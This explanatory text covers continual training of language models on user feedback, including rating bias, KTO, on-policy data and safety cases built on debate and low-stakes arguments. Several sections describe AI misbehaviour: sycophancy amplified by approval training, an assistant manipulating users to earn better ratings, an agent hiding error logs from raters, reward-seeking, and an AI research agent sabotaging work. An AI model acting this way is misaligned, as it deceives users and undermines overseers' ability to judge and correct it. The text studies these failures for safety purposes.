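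A developer that uses feedback only to measure quality might track the share of thumbs-down ratings after each release and let engineers decide how to respond if it rises, so a misleading figure does no harm unless someone acts on it.

Storing feedback for the next release gives staff time to remove spam, add annotators' comparisons and test the result. In 2022, Interconnects described this as normal for machine-learning services, most of which trained on customers' behaviour only in batches. Restoring the old checkpoint after a bad release solves only the immediate problem, because the next release may well have the same fault if the faulty data stay in the training set.

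Live updating shortens the cycle. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which the developer deploys a model, collects records of its work for users, uses them to train the model on its own servers, and deploys the result. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a coding assistant whose developer, Cursor, can complete the loop in about five hours, including automated tests. At that pace, a flaw that the tests miss also affects the next round of data, because users are reacting to the flawed model.

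Frequent updates also undermine earlier safety work. A released model accumulates benchmark reports, integration tests, outside approvals and red-team reviews, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. These all apply to one specific set of weights. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that when a developer keeps training a model in service, losing this certification is a bigger drawback than the computing time required.

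### Adapting to one user

Developers can avoid changing the shared weights by storing what they learn about each user separately. The simplest form is a memory, a set of text notes that the system adds to the user's later prompts. A larger store needs retrieval, which searches past corrections for those that resemble the current request. Some systems instead train an adapter, a small set of extra weights for one user. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a typical adapter multiplies two thin matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, and adds the product to the original matrix. The two thin matrices have about 65,000 weights in total, compared with 16.8 million in the original.

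The shared model's test results remain valid, but they don't cover its behaviour with every possible memory or adapter. Users can read text notes and delete any that are wrong, but nobody can read an adapter that way. Errors that affect one person are also hard for the developer to notice because they barely change any average.

*Learning on the Job* (2026) shows that stored lessons can help agents whose weights are frozen. With a store of lessons, Mistral Large solved several tasks that it had failed on every attempt without one. Many other tasks remained unsolved, and Claude Sonnet 5 failed a couple that it had occasionally solved without the store. Those losses could be due to chance, since there were so few attempts per task.

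A harder problem is deciding how widely a correction applies. Suppose a user replies to a draft email, "Too long, and use British spelling." The spelling probably applies to everything the person writes, but the complaint about length may concern only this email. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) treats this as a question of scope, since one reply can call for several changes under different conditions, or give no reliable basis for a lasting change. Applying a correction too widely is a nuisance when it affects one user's memory, but if it enters the shared weights, people who never asked for British spelling get it too.

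### Why preference training does not carry over directly

Preference training depends on comparisons between answers to the same prompt, but a user normally sees only one answer. A developer could compare a thumbs-up from one conversation with a thumbs-down from another, but the ratings may differ because of the prompts rather than the answers. People who ask for a birthday greeting are easier to please than people who ask why their program crashes. When an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, the prompt's difficulty affects both answers and cancels out.

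Feedback may also come late. Jackson and colleagues receive feedback on a suggested edit within an hour, but they expect longer waits as agents take on longer tasks. They also expect the later feedback to be clearer, because users will be judging a finished piece of work.

Even an immediate reaction can be about something other than the answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that heart reactions to answers from Meta's assistant cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bond with the AI. Users often add a heart to close a conversation warmly, so it may be little more than a way to say goodbye.

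Most users give no rating. Only about 0.1% of the Meta assistant's messages received a heart. The main problem is that people who respond differ from people who don't. The low rate alone would not matter much to a service with millions of users, since 0.1% of a billion messages is still a million.

### How the worse answer can get better ratings

Suppose a developer tries two answer styles on 10,000 users each. Style A satisfies 80% of its users and style B satisfies 60%. Satisfied users click thumbs-up 1% of the time for A and 4% of the time for B, perhaps because B is chattier and more inviting. Dissatisfied users click thumbs-down 5% of the time for both.

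| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 240 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 100 | 200 |
| Positive share of ratings | 44% | 55% |

A developer who goes by the ratings will choose B and leave an extra 2,000 people in every 10,000 dissatisfied. A bigger trial would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice, because the expected shares would still be 44% and 55% even with ten million users per style.

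To see when this happens, let $q$ be the share of satisfied users, $r_+$ the rate at which they click thumbs-up and $r_-$ the rate at which dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. The ratio of positive to negative ratings is

$$\frac{\text{thumbs-up}}{\text{thumbs-down}} = \frac{q}{1-q} \times \frac{r_+}{r_-}$$

Style A has 4 satisfied users for every dissatisfied one and style B has 1.5, so A's ratio is about 2.7 times B's. If dissatisfied users are equally likely to click thumbs-down for either style, B gets better ratings once its satisfied users are more than 2.7 times as likely as A's to click thumbs-up. Here they are four times as likely, so B gets the better ratings.

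The error cannot be detected from the rating counts alone. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that the counts give two equations for three unknowns, which are the share of users who are satisfied and the rates at which satisfied users click thumbs-up and dissatisfied users click thumbs-down. B would also get 240 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down if it satisfied 80% of users, 3% of the satisfied users clicked thumbs-up, and 10% of the dissatisfied users clicked thumbs-down.

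Morandi and Viswanathan tested possible corrections on a public dataset, treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality of the answers and simulating which answers received ratings. About 62% of the answers were good, but when bad answers were up to ten times as likely to draw a rating, only 26% of the ratings were positive. Weighting each topic by its true share of traffic raised the estimated share of good answers to 38%, because complaints were also overrepresented within each topic. Adding rough assumptions about how often satisfied and dissatisfied people respond raised the estimate to 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%.

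This was a favourable test because the assumed thumbs-up rate centred on 7%, the average rate in the simulation. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest reusing such assumptions across model versions as long as the rating buttons stay the same. That would fail in the example above, where the buttons are identical but the style of the answers changes how often people click.

A safer check is to have people judge a random sample of all conversations, rated or not. With 400 conversations per style, the 20-point gap between A and B would have a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to identify the better style. But the judges would still have to infer from the transcript whether the user was satisfied.

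### What silence means

Implicit feedback has a similar problem, because most people leave no visible sign of what they thought. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, use the example of copying an answer. They write the observed reaction as

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

where $Y^*$ is 1 if the user likes the answer and $T$ is 1 if the user is disposed to act on that opinion. A copy appears only when both are 1. If the user likes the answer with probability $p$ and would act with probability $t$, independently, the chance that someone who didn't copy it liked it anyway is

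$$P(Y^* = 1 \mid Y = 0) = \frac{p(1-t)}{1-pt}$$

If 80% of users like an answer and 90% of those would copy it, as they might with a useful piece of code, the probability that a user who doesn't copy it liked it is 29%. In casual conversation, where perhaps 2% of those who like an answer would copy it, that probability stays at about 80%. A developer who counts all such silence as dislike will therefore penalise good conversation far more than good code.

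Wang and colleagues train one model to estimate $p$ and another to estimate $t$, then use those estimates to treat each silent case as partly liked and partly disliked. On a public safety dataset, their reward model explained 79% of the variation in the true labels, compared with 55% for a model that counted silence as dislike. But the silence was simulated, and the correction is unbiased only if the estimated probabilities are right, which is hard to check because the data give only the product $pt$. For example, an answer that 80% of users like and 10% of those users copy gets as many copies as one that 10% like and 80% of those users copy.

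The method also assumes that nobody copies an answer they dislike. Programmers often copy code before they find out that it doesn't run.

### Predicting reactions

One standard remedy for the missing comparison is to train a classifier that predicts the reaction itself. Let $s$ be 1 if an answer received a positive reaction and 0 if it did not. The classifier outputs a probability $p(x, y)$ for prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and training minimises

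$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\big[s \log p(x, y) + (1 - s)\log(1 - p(x, y))\big]$$

Han and colleagues built their classifier from a language model with 8 billion parameters and a million example conversations, each up to ten turns long. Hearts were so rare that the researchers raised the share of training examples with hearts from 0.1% to 10%. This multiplies the classifier's predicted odds of a heart by about 111, so a predicted 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%. The ranking of answers stays the same because the same factor applies to all of them.

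Developers can average the classifier's scores over a fixed set of prompts to compare checkpoints before release. They can also use the score as a reward in reinforcement learning, usually alongside other rewards and a KL penalty. The classifier predicts clicks, not satisfaction. In the two-style example, a perfectly accurate classifier would give A a 0.8% chance of a thumbs-up and B a 2.4% chance, so training on its score would push the model towards B, the worse style.

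Han and colleagues found that their classifier sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send a heart when an assistant refuses their request. Filtering the training data barely helped, so they relied on a separate safety reward to offset the bias.

### Learning from good and bad labels

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) trains the policy directly on answers labelled good or bad. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) based it on the finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

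Like DPO, KTO scores an answer by how much training has changed its probability relative to the starting model:

$$r(x, y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then compares this score with a reference point, $z_0$, which is the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Each answer has a value

$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x, y))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

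and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x, y)\big]$$

where $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U$ for a bad one. The loss falls as good answers rise above the reference point and bad ones fall below it. In DPO, the losing answer provides the point of comparison. KTO uses $z_0$ instead, so it doesn't need a second answer to the same prompt.

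Computing $z_0$ exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use a biased estimate that takes little compute. They pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log ratios, and replace a negative average with zero.

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad labels. The researchers recommend choosing them so that $\lambda_D n_D / (\lambda_U n_U)$ lies between 1 and 1.5, where $n_D$ and $n_U$ are the numbers of good and bad examples. With 1,000 good labels, 10,000 bad ones and $\lambda_U = 1$, $\lambda_D$ would be between 10 and 15.

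The sigmoid is steepest at the reference point, so answers whose scores are far above or below it have little effect on training. This gives some protection against accidental clicks and other wrong labels. It can also cause underfitting, because difficult examples that the policy needs to learn from may have little effect too. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when feedback consists of good and bad labels, especially in unequal numbers. They expect DPO to work better for comparisons with little noise or contradiction.

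To check that KTO could work without pairs, its developers kept only one answer per prompt from a public dataset, which cut the training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's own in 63% of cases, compared with 60% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs. The experiment shows that KTO can work without pairs, but not that it is better than DPO, because the margins of error were almost 4 points. The labels came from annotators' comparisons, so the experiment could not test how well KTO works with users' biased responses.

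KTO has no built-in correction for that bias. In the two-style example, style B has 240 good labels and 200 bad ones, while style A has 80 good and 100 bad. Equal weights fall within the recommended range here. With those weights, the first updates would make B more likely and A less likely.

A good or bad label also discards whatever the user wrote. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, note that "redundant but correct" and "compact but full of typos" could both become a score of 0.8. They train a model to produce an answer $y$ from the prompt and the comment $c$ that the answer received, aiming for

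$$\pi(y \mid x, c) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, P(c \mid x, y)$$

The developer can then supply a favourable comment and ask the model for an answer likely to earn it. In pilot experiments, this matched or beat methods that turn feedback into scores. The method still depends on who comments and why, and people can praise answers that don't deserve it.

### Fresh answers and old logs

A log contains reactions only to answers that an earlier model gave. If that model always answered at length, its log contains no evidence about how users would react to short answers.

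Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why on-policy data, which come from the model being updated, can speed up training. Each update makes good answers more likely, so the next batch contains more of them and provides more useful comparisons. In their mathematical setting, learning to within an error of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of comparisons on the order of

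$$C \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} \;\text{ with on-policy data}, \qquad \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2} \;\text{ with data from the starting model only}$$

where $C$ measures how poorly the starting model covers the answers that matter. Halving the error takes four times as much data from the starting model, but only a fixed additional amount of on-policy data. The result assumes Bradley-Terry preferences, a simple class of policies and large enough batches. It also assumes that someone always supplies a comparison, which users seldom do.

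Fresh data are not always better than static data. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used an automated judge to label both kinds. One round of training on on-policy data raised Llama-3's win rate on a standard test by 9.5 points, compared with 3.1 for static data. Zephyr, a weaker model, gained 12.7 points from static data and 5.6 from on-policy data. After that first round on static data, on-policy data helped Zephyr more. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs varied examples, and benefits from its own answers once they are good enough.

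The best training data also depends on the task. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) reports that on-policy data worked better for maths and code, off-policy data worked better for open-ended tasks such as creative writing, and a mixture outperformed either alone. Changing the training method can reduce the need for fresh data. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) modified DPO, KTO and GRPO so that training on stored data could match online training while running up to six times faster.

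Product logs have an additional bias, because the old model chose which answers people saw. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) describes a correction called inverse propensity scoring. If the old policy $\mu$ produced the logged answers and $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, the developer estimates the new policy's average reward as

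$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i\, \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

Suppose the old model gave short answers 10% of the time and the new one gives them 50% of the time. Each logged short answer then gets a weight of five. To calculate this weight, the developer must have recorded the old model's probabilities, and weighting cannot supply answers that the old model never gave.

Long answers make the weights unstable. If the new policy gives each token in a 200-token answer a probability 5% higher than the old one did, the answer's weight is $1.05^{200}$, or about 17,000. A handful of conversations can then dominate the estimate. The correction also does not remove the response bias, because it adjusts for which answers the model gave and not for which users reacted.

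Developers can avoid much of this by refreshing the data. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) points out that an offline method with regularly updated data is effectively an online one. Jackson and colleagues say they keep their cycle short partly because training on older data would raise the risk of overoptimisation. But short cycles work poorly when feedback is slow. If a developer updates a model every five hours and a user takes a week to discover that an answer was wrong, the complaint arrives more than 30 checkpoints later.

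## What theory predicts when a model is trained on approval

Even a complete and prompt record of people's reactions would measure only approval, and people sometimes approve of bad answers. Theory supports two opposite expectations about further training. One is that the harder a developer trains a model on approval, the more it gives answers that people like but that don't serve them. The other is that a developer who keeps retraining a model on good judgments of its real work can limit the harm it does, even when users start asking for new things.

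### A toy model of overoptimisation

Suppose every answer is either correct or incorrect and contains some amount of flattery. Quality $q$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, and the starting model is right half the time. Flattery $f$ follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, whether or not the answer is correct. Negative values mean bluntness. Raters, whether annotators or users, respond to both:

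$$\text{score} = q + f$$

Suppose also that flattery does some harm, because people trust flattering answers too readily, so that an answer's real value to the user is $q - f/2$.

The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's old probability by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. Since flattery and correctness are independent in the starting model, rewarding one does not change the other. The chance of a correct answer becomes $1/(1 + e^{-1/\beta})$, and average flattery becomes $0.25/\beta$, where 0.25 is the variance of the bell curve.

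| $\beta$ | Correct answers | Average flattery | Average score | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 50% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.50 | 1.38 | 0.63 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 1.00 | 1.98 | 0.48 |
| 0.125 | 99.97% | 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

Moderate training helps, even though the score is flawed. With more training, correctness can barely improve, but flattery can keep rising. Flattery accounts for half of each small gain in score at the start and 93% by $\beta = 0.25$. A developer who watches only the score sees it improve in every row of the table.

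The fall in value depends on the assumptions. If flattery were useless but harmless, value would level off near 1. If quality had its own bell curve with no ceiling, quality and flattery would rise in a fixed proportion, and users would keep gaining as long as quality's variance was more than half of flattery's. Value falls when quality reaches its limit first and what replaces it harms the user. Experiments with learned reward models show scores rising while quality falls.

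A developer can get the same effect without changing any weights by using best-of-$N$ selection, which samples $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. If one answer in ten is flattering and those answers always score highest, the chance of returning a flattering one is $1 - 0.9^N$. That is 10% for one sample, 34% for four and 81% for sixteen.

### When agreement earns more reward

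Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for any behaviour $g(y)$ that an answer can show. In the notation used so far, training changes the behaviour's average level by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g(y),\, e^{r(y)/\beta}\big)$$

Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when its covariance with $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive among the starting model's own answers, meaning that answers with more of the behaviour tend to have higher values of $e^{r/\beta}$.

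Take agreement with a user's false belief. If the starting model agrees with probability $p$, the formula becomes

$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over agreeing answers and $m_0$ is the same average over answers that correct the user. A model that almost always corrects a particular mistake has a very small $p$, so training has little agreement to amplify unless the gap in rewards is enormous.

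The gap in rewards comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Shapira and colleagues show that if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing answers get the higher average reward exactly when the average log-odds of raters choosing agreement is positive. That average can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are plainly dangerous and lose 99% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, because the dangerous answers lose so heavily.

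The effect of these rewards depends on how strongly the developer trains on them. Very gentle training, with $\beta$ above about 11, slightly reduces agreement. With stronger training, at $\beta = 1$, a model that started by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing 57% of the time. Once training has eliminated the dangerous answers, it can't improve the reward any further by removing them, but it can keep making the mild ones more common. A trial run with light training could therefore show agreement falling even though stronger training would raise it.

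Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first reply, had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored the answers. Agreement got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-$N$ selection with the same reward models then increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The 30–40% figure may not carry over to ordinary use, because the researchers told the model which side to take, and a model choosing for itself might agree or correct less bluntly.

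The paper also conjectures that a rater who shares the user's misconception will prefer an answer that confirms it, and that the person who wrote the prompt is the most likely to share it. InstructGPT's annotators mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, whereas users of a deployed model nearly always judge answers to their own. If the conjecture is right, users' ratings should produce more sycophantic rewards than independent annotators' ratings do, but the paper doesn't test this.

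Its proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is $\beta \log(m_1/m_0)$, or zero if that is negative. In the example, with $\beta = 1$, it is 0.30. A developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, including when an answer tactfully avoids mentioning a problem. Training could also exploit the detector's mistakes, just as it exploits the raters'.

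### Traits that nobody rewarded

Replacing human approval with an objective check removes the raters' bias, but it does not guarantee that a model will stop deferring to users. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, track how any trait $s$ of a model's answers changes over one update. If $\omega$ is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, then

$$\text{change in average trait} = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

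This is a form of the Price equation, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection. The sycophancy formula above is the special case in which $\omega = e^{r/\beta}/Z$.

Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model, with half a billion parameters, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestions had been right at least half the time in training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When they had been right 25% of the time or less, which is no better than guessing among four options, it showed almost no tendency to follow them. The most likely explanation is that copying a useful hint was easier than doing the sum. A stronger model that could do the sum might not learn the same habit.

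The equation requires the model's probabilities before and after an update, so it can account for a change that has happened but can't predict the next one. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to measure the training pressures themselves. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computing favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and supply it. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis using a toy model. In that model, sufficiently diverse training lets reward-seeking dominate even if it was very rare at the start.

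The evidence for reward-seeking is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) took four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training and taught each one that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The two models differ in too many ways for the failed replication to show which condition matters.

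### Incentives to change the rater

A conversation can change a rater's tastes, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when an agent has an instrumental goal to tamper with its reward process, meaning that tampering would help it obtain more reward. The paper distinguishes tampering with the rule that assigns rewards from tampering with the information that the rule receives. For a chatbot rated by its users, the nearest equivalents are changing what users regard as a good answer and misreporting what the chatbot has done.

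Whether the incentive exists depends on which ratings the developer credits to which answers. Imagine a conversation with ten rated messages. An honest assistant gets 0.6 for each, a total of 6.0. Another assistant opens by persuading the user that checking sources is a waste of time. That message gets only 0.5, but the user then rates the other nine 0.8 each, for a total of 7.7. Training favours the honest opening if the developer credits each message only with its own rating, but it favours the persuasion if the developer credits the opening with the whole conversation's total. Experiments with simulated users have produced manipulation of this general kind. Everitt and colleagues describe design principles that together remove the incentive for both types of tampering. Crediting messages one at a time is a cruder precaution, and an answer can still influence its own rating, for example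 through flattery.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though it were absent, and warns that a change in the training regime can reveal it. Going from training on single messages to training on whole conversations could be such a change. The wider problem is auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's behaviour changes the inputs it later receives. In the paper's example, a developer judges a recommendation system by how accurately it predicts clicks, and the system can score better either by improving its predictions or by changing its users so that they become easier to predict.

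Users don't have to change their minds for this to happen, because they can also leave. Suppose half of a chatbot's users enjoy flattery and half dislike it:

| | Flattering style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| Users who enjoy flattery | 90% satisfied | 60% satisfied |
| Users who dislike flattery | 40% satisfied | 80% satisfied |
| Everyone at release | 65% | 70% |
| Everyone after half of those who dislike flattery quit | 73% | 67% |

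A fair comparison at release would favour the plain style. If the developer releases the flattering style instead, measured satisfaction rises by eight points because dissatisfied users quit, though nobody is any happier. A new comparison among the remaining users would then favour flattery. The model does not have to plan this for it to happen. Including the users who left would correct the comparison, but they no longer send feedback.

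### What raters cannot see

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what an agent did. In one example, an agent installing a driver can use a command that keeps error messages out of the log the rater reads, so the rater must guess whether an empty log means success.

Suppose a working installation is worth 1, a failed one is worth −1, and 60% succeed, so the true average is 0.2. A rater who thinks an empty log hides a failure 10% of the time will rate an empty log 0.8. An agent that hides every error therefore averages 0.8, while one that reports its errors gets 0.8 for each success and −1 for each failure, which averages 0.08.

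A more suspicious rater would not remove the incentive to hide errors. If the rater correctly believes that 40% of empty logs hide a failure, the score for an empty log falls to 0.2, which is accurate on average. But after a failure, hiding the errors still scores 0.2 and showing them scores −1, so training still favours hiding. Because an empty log gets the same score whether the driver works or is broken, somebody has to test the driver to remove the incentive.

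Users may discover the problem when they later try the driver. That helps training only if they trace the failure to the answer and report it, and if the developer matches the late report to that answer.

Raters can also disagree because of information that the reward model isn't given, which *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) calls hidden context. Suppose 60% of the people asking about a drug dose are nurses, who get a value of 1 from a terse answer, and 40% are patients, who misread it and get −2. A fuller answer is worth 0 to both. If each person votes for the answer that suits them, the terse answer wins 60% of comparisons, and its Bradley-Terry reward is higher by $\log(60/40)$, or 0.41. It gets the higher reward despite an average value of −0.2 because votes don't measure how much each person gains or loses.

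As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that predicts a distribution of values for each answer instead of one number. A wide distribution is a sign of hidden context, and the developer can use it to avoid answers that some people would find very bad. But a 60–40 split in the comparisons looks the same whether nurses and patients disagree or everyone is undecided. The paper leaves open when comparisons contain enough information to recover the distribution. If the developer can find out who is asking, it is simpler to add that fact to the reward model's input.

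### Continued training as a safeguard

These arguments all concern bad judgments. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 experiments on learning from comparisons, asks what continued training could achieve if the judgments are good. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This definition excludes situations in which a system could corrupt its own training, or take control from people, before the next update.

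Let the system make $T$ decisions. Define $U_t(y)$ as the expected utility if it gives output $y$ at step $t$ and then behaves as intended at every later step. Let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to this utility, and let $k$ be the latency, the number of steps before training can take a decision into account. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a model that behaves as intended throughout, on the order of

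$$\rho k \sqrt{T}$$

The argument starts by breaking the total loss into single decisions. Imagine a series of worlds. In world 0 the well-behaved model makes every decision. In world 1 the actual model makes the first decision and the well-behaved one makes the rest, and so on up to world $T$, where the actual model makes them all. Each world differs from its neighbour by only one decision, so if $y_t$ is the actual output at step $t$ and $y_t^*$ the well-behaved one,

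$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\,\big]$$

If the developer could score each output by $U_t$, ordinary reinforcement learning on the system's real work would reduce the terms of this sum. For convex loss functions, which have a single valley, standard results in online learning guarantee that the sum grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

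If training continues after release, the developer doesn't have to anticipate what users will ask. When requests change, the model may do badly for a while, but the new requests enter the training data and it adapts. If no small set of decisions matters much, the mistakes it makes in the meantime do little harm.

The guarantee assumes a convex loss function, which language models don't have. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold in practice relative to the best behaviour that training can readily find, but his argument is heuristic. The bound also weakens as $k$, the number of decisions between updates, grows. Ignoring constants, the average loss after $T$ decisions is at most $\rho k/\sqrt{T}$. With 1,000 decisions between updates, that is $0.1\rho$ after 100 million decisions. With a million between updates, which a popular chatbot could easily reach, the bound is uninformative until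 the service has made more than a trillion decisions. This is a worst-case limit, and actual performance could be far better.

The bigger assumption concerns the score. $U_t$ includes everything that follows from an answer, such as a belief the user later acts on, whereas a thumbs-up reflects only what the user knew and felt when clicking. Christiano acknowledges that nobody can compute $U_t$ exactly, partly because some consequences take years to appear, and treats finding a good enough objective as the main difficulty.

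### Training during deployment in a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses the low-stakes argument to plan a safety case, which would set out the reasons and evidence for believing that a particular system will be safe in the setting where it will work. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, and then the company resets the datacentre.

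The judgments come from debate. Two models argue over whether an answer is right, and a model that simulates human judges decides the points on which the dispute turns. The hope is that people can then judge work too difficult for them to assess unaided. The sketch makes four claims:

- Training has taught the models to play the debate game well.
- Playing it well means giving correct answers in all but a small fraction of cases, $\varepsilon'$.
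- Training during deployment keeps the error rate from drifting past a limit, $\varepsilon$.
- At that error rate, the agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the third claim, the developer continues the debates after release. Every answer and action goes to a debate, and the developer retrains the models on the outcomes every $k$ steps. This retraining keeps pushing the models towards correct answers, even if the research questions change or a model behaved well before release only because it was in training. The developer also trains a checker to debate each finished paper several times, and uses the paper only if it passes every debate.

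The fourth claim compares the expected number of bad actions with the number that sabotage would need. If the agent takes 2,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, the expected number of bad actions is 20. The case holds if sabotage would need far more than 20, even assuming that each bad action is as harmful as possible. Buhl and colleagues warn that training during deployment may make the agent more capable, so that it could do the same damage in fewer actions.

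They do not assume perfect judges. Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones, such as a weakness for arguments that play on people's emotions, will not. Allowing for a persistent error rate changes the bound on total loss to the order of

$$\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T$$

Dividing by $T$ gives an average loss of $\rho k/\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon'$. With $k = 1{,}000$ and $\varepsilon' = 0.05$, the average loss is $0.15\rho$ after 100 million decisions and $0.06\rho$ after 10 billion, and it never falls below $0.05\rho$. Retraining more often shrinks only the first term.

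Partly for this reason, the sketch excludes questions that involve value judgments, where the researchers expect people to be more biased. That would exclude much of what users ask a chatbot. The sketch also needs evidence that the models aren't avoiding well-rewarded behaviour to keep training from reinforcing it, and nobody yet knows how to get such evidence reliably. Buhl and colleagues say that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

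*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from established practice. In older safety-critical industries, a safety case accompanies a system throughout its life, whereas AI researchers have tended to present one after development, as a justification. The criticism applies especially to models that are trained during deployment, because a safety case written at release, like other safety work done by then, covers only the released checkpoint.

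### When more training makes things worse

The bound for imperfect judges treats $\varepsilon'$ as a constant, but in the toy model the harm from bad judgments grows as training continues. Suppose a developer retrains a live model in rounds on fresh ratings and measures the KL penalty each time from the latest checkpoint. Each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$, so four rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ are equivalent to one round at $\beta = 0.125$. The first round raises the value to the user from 0.50 to 0.63, but after the fourth it is 0.00. The ratings are up to date and come from real use, as the low-stakes argument requires, but raters favor flattery just as much in every round. If people rated answers by their real value, $q - f/2$, the same four rounds would keep improving the model.

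Measuring the KL penalty from a fixed starting point would prevent this build-up, but it would also limit how far the model can adapt to new requests. That adaptation is what makes continued training attractive, and it comes from the same updates that cause the dangerous drift.

The case for continued training is therefore strongest where people can find out whether an answer worked and undo its effects if it didn't. A coding assistant nearly meets both conditions, because a programmer can run the tests, see a failure within the hour and restore the old file, although security flaws may stay hidden for months. Advice about a marriage falls much further short. The user may never learn what a different answer would have led to, may like the advice because it takes their side, and can't undo a separation by restoring an earlier version of the model. The size of $\rho$ depends on what people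 do with the answers, which the developer doesn't control.

Christiano points out that even a low-stakes world can go badly wrong through many small changes that people don't understand, though each would be easy to correct if somebody noticed it. Users whose expectations have shifted along with the model are likely to miss these changes, and so is a reward model trained on their ratings. The developer therefore needs some judgments that the model has had little chance to influence, such as independent annotators' ratings of a random sample of conversations, or checks on whether code the model wrote still works a month later.

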